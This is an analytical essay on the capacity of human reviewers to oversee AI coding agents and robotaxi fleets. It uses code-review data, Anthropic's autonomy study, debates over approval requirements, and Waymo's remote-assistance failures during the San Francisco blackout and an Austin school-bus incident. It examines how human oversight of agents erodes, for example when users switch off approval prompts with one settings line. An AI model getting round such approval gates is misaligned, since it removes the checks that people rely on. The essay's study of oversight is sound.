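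The company had put speed first, the condition under which Romanchuk and Bondar argue that verification collapses. Yet commented reviews held steady when the load doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept examining a few changes and approved the rest with little scrutiny, instead of spreading their time so thinly that they understood nothing.

The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones stayed flat. The lost human review may have caught few serious defects, or automated review may have caught them instead. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, so their results rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

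Spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times, so returns to compute clearly diminished. But the company was replacing human review with software in the same months, so these figures can't show how much output would have risen if the review rules had stayed the same.

Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author, after allowing for size. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports a far larger increase of 441.5 percent in median review time as teams adopted AI, based on data the vendor Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Average review time in the same data only doubled, which is strange given the rise in the median. The 20 percent estimate rests on a much clearer comparison.

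### Public repositories

Open-source records, by contrast, show that human review of agent-written code became more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written ones. People who had at first merged agents' work without review came to review it much as they did other people's.

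The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human participation in 84 percent of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, but notes that maintainers may look at a change without leaving a comment.

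Review time also varies between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared how often projects later undid the work of five coding agents. The odds of code being undone were half those of human-written code for the best agent and 31 percent higher for the worst. A project that accepts work from both might reasonably spend more reviewer time on the worst agent's code, a difference that a single h for "AI code" would hide.

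### Automating the second gate

Software is already taking over this review too. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a group of agents that reviews a pull request in about 20 minutes. In Anthropic's own use, the agents raised issues in 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, and engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as wrong. These figures don't measure how many defects the agents missed, which a company needs to know before it drops human review.

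*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should drop code review because agents can already do everything it is for, and a mandatory human reviewer delays delivery while giving only an appearance of assurance. Anthropic is more cautious, and its employee Cat Wu told O'Reilly that the company's engineers must still understand every line an agent writes, at least for now. Taken literally, that rule makes human review time a strict ceiling on agent deployment again. *Beyond Code Generation* recommends scaling review to risk, so that a documentation fix gets little attention and a security change gets several independent checks.

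### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

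This may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. A turn without approval stops can run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt it, so interruptions per turn could rise even if the user pays less attention per minute. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day and was not a typical user. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). These figures don't measure how many harmful actions people stopped.

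The study also looked at almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. If people had to approve only those, the four reviewers could support 15,000 actions an hour instead of 120. However, Claude classified the actions one at a time, and a reversible action can still do damage. People would also still have to make other decisions. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was asking for approval 11 percent of the time and offering a choice between approaches 35 percent of the time, and a safety classifier can't make that choice for the user.

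Agents in other industries had less autonomy, at least in 2025. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or on trial in fields such as banking and healthcare, and found that 68 percent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. If that person spends 2 minutes checking ten steps, review takes 12 seconds a step, so even these cautious systems are chains in the sense of the earlier theory. Two thirds of the systems could also take minutes or longer to respond, so waiting for a reviewer matters less.

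In the same survey, 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent. This figure describes how teams judge whether a system works, not the share of its actions that people approved. Pan and colleagues found many respondents through their own networks and finished collecting data in November 2025. They advise against reading the percentages as fixed rates.

### The dispute over keeping people in the loop

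Anthropic argues against laws that would make people approve every action an agent takes, because such laws would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks people need to be able to step in when it matters. The usage records support its objection to these laws. Users can get around an approval requirement with one line in a settings file, so the requirement would protect very little.

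Mitchell and colleagues agree that constant prompts exhaust people, but they argue that supervising agents weakens the skills supervision requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. If they are right, auto mode saves users attention today but leaves them less prepared to take over after three blocks, because they may have judged few commands in months.

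They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise while it works. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that skills decline. Their evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation, studies of tasks such as essay writing, and developers' own accounts. None of it comes from tracking people who approve agents' actions over time. Someone could test the claim by planting harmful requests among those that auto mode hands back to users, and comparing people who have used it for a week with those who have used it for a year.

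Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, focus more on the resources and control that overseers have. From fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They want employers to assign oversight only to people who are also given the time, training, authority and expertise for it. Otherwise the overseer becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures that others caused. They don't defend requiring approval for every action, which they say would remove much of the agents' practical value.

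All three accept that people can't check everything, but they disagree about what employers and developers owe to the people who do the checking. The remedies use up review capacity. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and regular practice without AI. If these took a fifth of the four reviewers' time, the most they could review would fall from 120 actions an hour to 96. They would still catch more problems in total if their catch rate rose by more than a quarter, but nobody has measured whether it would.

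They also recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not be someone who benefits from approving its output. A programmer using Claude Code has both roles, and can switch off the approval prompts when they interrupt the work. A separate reviewer would not have that reason to switch them off. If the programmer also couldn't change the reviewer's settings, the approval requirement would hold, and the programmer's agents would have to wait for approval.

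## Robotaxi remote assistance as a working case

With robotaxis, the reviewer is already separate from the user. When a driverless car can't interpret a situation, its software sends a question to a worker in an operations centre. That worker may be on another continent and also answers questions from the rest of the fleet.

Seven US companies, including Aurora (2026), Waymo and Zoox, described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey. At Waymo, a worker with the right certification looks at the scene and answers the car's query or suggests a path. The exchange usually takes seconds. The worker then returns to a common pool that takes requests from any car, and nobody watches a particular car throughout its trip.

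The car's software normally makes the final decision. A Waymo car can reject a suggested path, or delay taking it because a cyclist is about to ride in front of the car. Tesla gives its workers more control than the other companies do, letting them drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

Many of these requests don't involve gated actions. Waymo says its software resolves most requests before a worker answers, and an Aurora truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's system is closer to a gate, because workers approve driving choices that could take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. The software must also approve each of these choices when it carries out the manoeuvre.

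### One worker for 43 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one worker per 43 cars, but some cars are always parked, charging or under repair. The fleet drove just over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If a car in service averages 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per worker. At 10 miles an hour, the ratio would be 34 per worker.

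The 70 workers are also not fully interchangeable. Each may take only the kinds of request they are certified for, and some belong to a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police.

The service has grown since then. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, compared with just over 400,000 in all six of Waymo's cities in February. Nearly half the miles had no passenger. Empty cars can need help too, so miles are a better guide than rides to the demand for remote workers. Waymo says better software keeps reducing requests per mile, so the number of workers may have grown more slowly than rides or miles.

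### China's fixed ratio

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require trained safety staff to ride in most autonomous vehicles but allow remote monitoring of driverless taxis. According to an industry analysis from The AV Market Strategist, quoted by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles on the road because of concerns about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule. The Chinese company Pony.ai reported one operator per 20 vehicles in early 2025 and aimed for one per 30 by the end of that year.

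A rule requiring one remote operator for every three cars would impose the fixed proportions of a Leontief production function. A company with 1,600 cars on the road would need about 533 operators, even if better software meant the cars rarely needed help. Without such a rule, Waymo's 70 workers could serve more cars as the software improved.

Waymo's lead over Pony.ai may be smaller than the same analysis concludes from their ratios of 43 and 20 vehicles per worker. Waymo's ratio divides its whole fleet by the workers on duty, whereas the Chinese rule counted only vehicles on the road. If Pony.ai followed the rule's method, Waymo's comparable figure is roughly 23 to 34. Pony.ai's figure is also a year older.

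### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that a car then waits for an answer (Waymo, 2026), so the crossings where a car asked for confirmation were gated actions.

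Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 over the whole day. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal. Workers fell behind, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a response, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

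Cars remained on the streets after the suspension because they still had to park or return to a depot. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. One stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

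Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city had already complained of slow answers during an emergency in June 2025, so the blackout doesn't fully explain the delays.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Over 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to move the rest. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area that day, so many must have stopped more than once, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

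### Why the average ratio says little

Suppose each confirmation takes 30 seconds of a worker's time and Waymo already had 70 workers on duty in December. Confirming all 7,000 crossings would have taken 3,500 minutes of work, and 70 workers supply 4,200 minutes every hour. Cars still waited, even though Waymo had far more reviewer time over the afternoon and evening as a whole than confirmations at the dark signals could have required.

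The requests came together, as in the queueing example where one fault stops many agents. If all 829 cars had asked at the same moment, 70 free workers taking 30 seconds per request would have answered them all within six minutes. The trouble lasted much longer, so a single burst can't fully explain it. A car that gets an answer soon reaches another dark signal and may ask again. Workers may also have needed more than 30 seconds to judge a chaotic intersection, or too few may have had the right certification.

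Unlike the waiting agents in the earlier queueing model, a car stalled in a traffic lane can generate more requests, because it blocks the cars behind it and some of those may then ask for help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. He speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of workers alone.

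The order in which workers answer cars matters a great deal in such a jam. Suppose ten cars are in a line, all waiting for one worker who needs 30 seconds for each. The first car moves after 30 seconds if the worker starts at the front, but no car moves for five minutes if the worker starts at the back.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in comments to Fortune (2025), and did not think the cars' software had failed. Operational and software failures are hard to separate here, because the software determined how often the cars sent confirmation requests. Nobody outside Waymo can determine which occurred. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which competes with Waymo for passengers, points out that the company withheld the number of requests, the response times and the number of cars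 that stalled while waiting.

### Fewer requests instead of more workers

If each request took 30 seconds, Waymo would need 415 workers to answer 829 simultaneous requests within a minute, almost six times as many as it had on duty in February. Nearly all of them would be idle on an ordinary day.

Waymo changed the software instead. It can now mark a region as having a power outage, and cars there use that information to handle dark signals with fewer confirmation requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals surge. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its service and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet.

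The ceiling H/h does not change, but fewer crossings count against it. Similarly, fewer commands count against the ceiling when a company lets its coding agents run routine commands without approval.

Whether this is safe depends on how many unsafe crossings the confirmations used to prevent, and Waymo gives no figure for how often a worker told a car not to cross. Suppose it happened once in 1,000 requests. Then seven of 7,000 crossings would have been unsafe, and cars that asked at a random fifth of signals would make five or six of those seven without a check. Cars that could tell which crossings were doubtful would make far fewer. The taxi drivers' filing cites anecdotal social media reports of Waymo cars running through dark intersections without stopping. If these reports are accurate, the cars were already crossing at some signals where asking a worker would have been useful.

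Zoox describes another remedy in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote workers are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. By making fewer robotaxis available, Zoox gives up rides to maintain its standard of review, as the fixed-proportions model predicts for a company at its ceiling. A company has to do this early, though, and Waymo did it only at 5:55 p.m., when its cars were already stuck.

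San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards in July, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth. Gridlock can have causes other than a shortage of remote workers.

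### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote workers also make mistakes when there is no emergency. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

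The car had acted correctly before it requested help, and without the worker's answer it would presumably have stayed where it was for longer. The human review therefore caused the violation it should have prevented. The software could reject the worker's advice, but that gave no protection because the answer concerned the same fact the software could not determine with confidence. Rejection works better when a worker suggests a path with a cyclist in it, because the car can detect the cyclist.

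*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, discusses the case and raises the questions of whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this one was in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against overseas staff. Haste is another possible cause. Waymo assesses its workers on handling time as well as correctness, but the board doesn't report how long this worker took or how many requests were waiting.

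One error is also not enough to show how common errors are. Austin's school district reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo told regulators that it was recalling 3,067 cars for a software update.

### The number that companies withhold

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote workers intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. Those percentages do not show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

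Nobody outside these companies can calculate the ceiling without the number of requests. The table shows what Waymo's 70 workers could support under three assumptions, if each answer takes 30 seconds and the cars drive as much as they did in February.

| Miles driven per answered request | Workers busy on average | Largest fleet for 70 workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 66 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 20 | 10,600 |
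| 50 | 4 | 53,000 |

Waymo's published figures fit all three rows. In February, it could have been almost at its ceiling, or it could have had enough workers for a fleet many times larger, not counting the reserve it needs for surges. The 70 workers can't be driving the cars remotely, since one person can't drive 23 cars at once. But they could answer three or four 30-second questions on every ride, so the staffing level doesn't prove, as The AV Market Strategist claims it does, that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

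Waymo objects that the raw number of requests would mislead people, because its software resolves most of them before a worker answers. This is a fair objection to using the number to measure how autonomous the cars are, as Markey's office does. It doesn't apply to the number of requests that workers answer. That number and the average handling time would be enough to calculate the ceiling.

California's regulator already collects reports of stops that last two minutes or more, and San Francisco wants it to publish them. The reports wouldn't show how many requests remote workers answer, and Waymo notes that it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed help. But if long stops became more frequent every Friday evening, a city would have reason to suspect that the workers were close to their limit, even if the company never disclosed its staffing.
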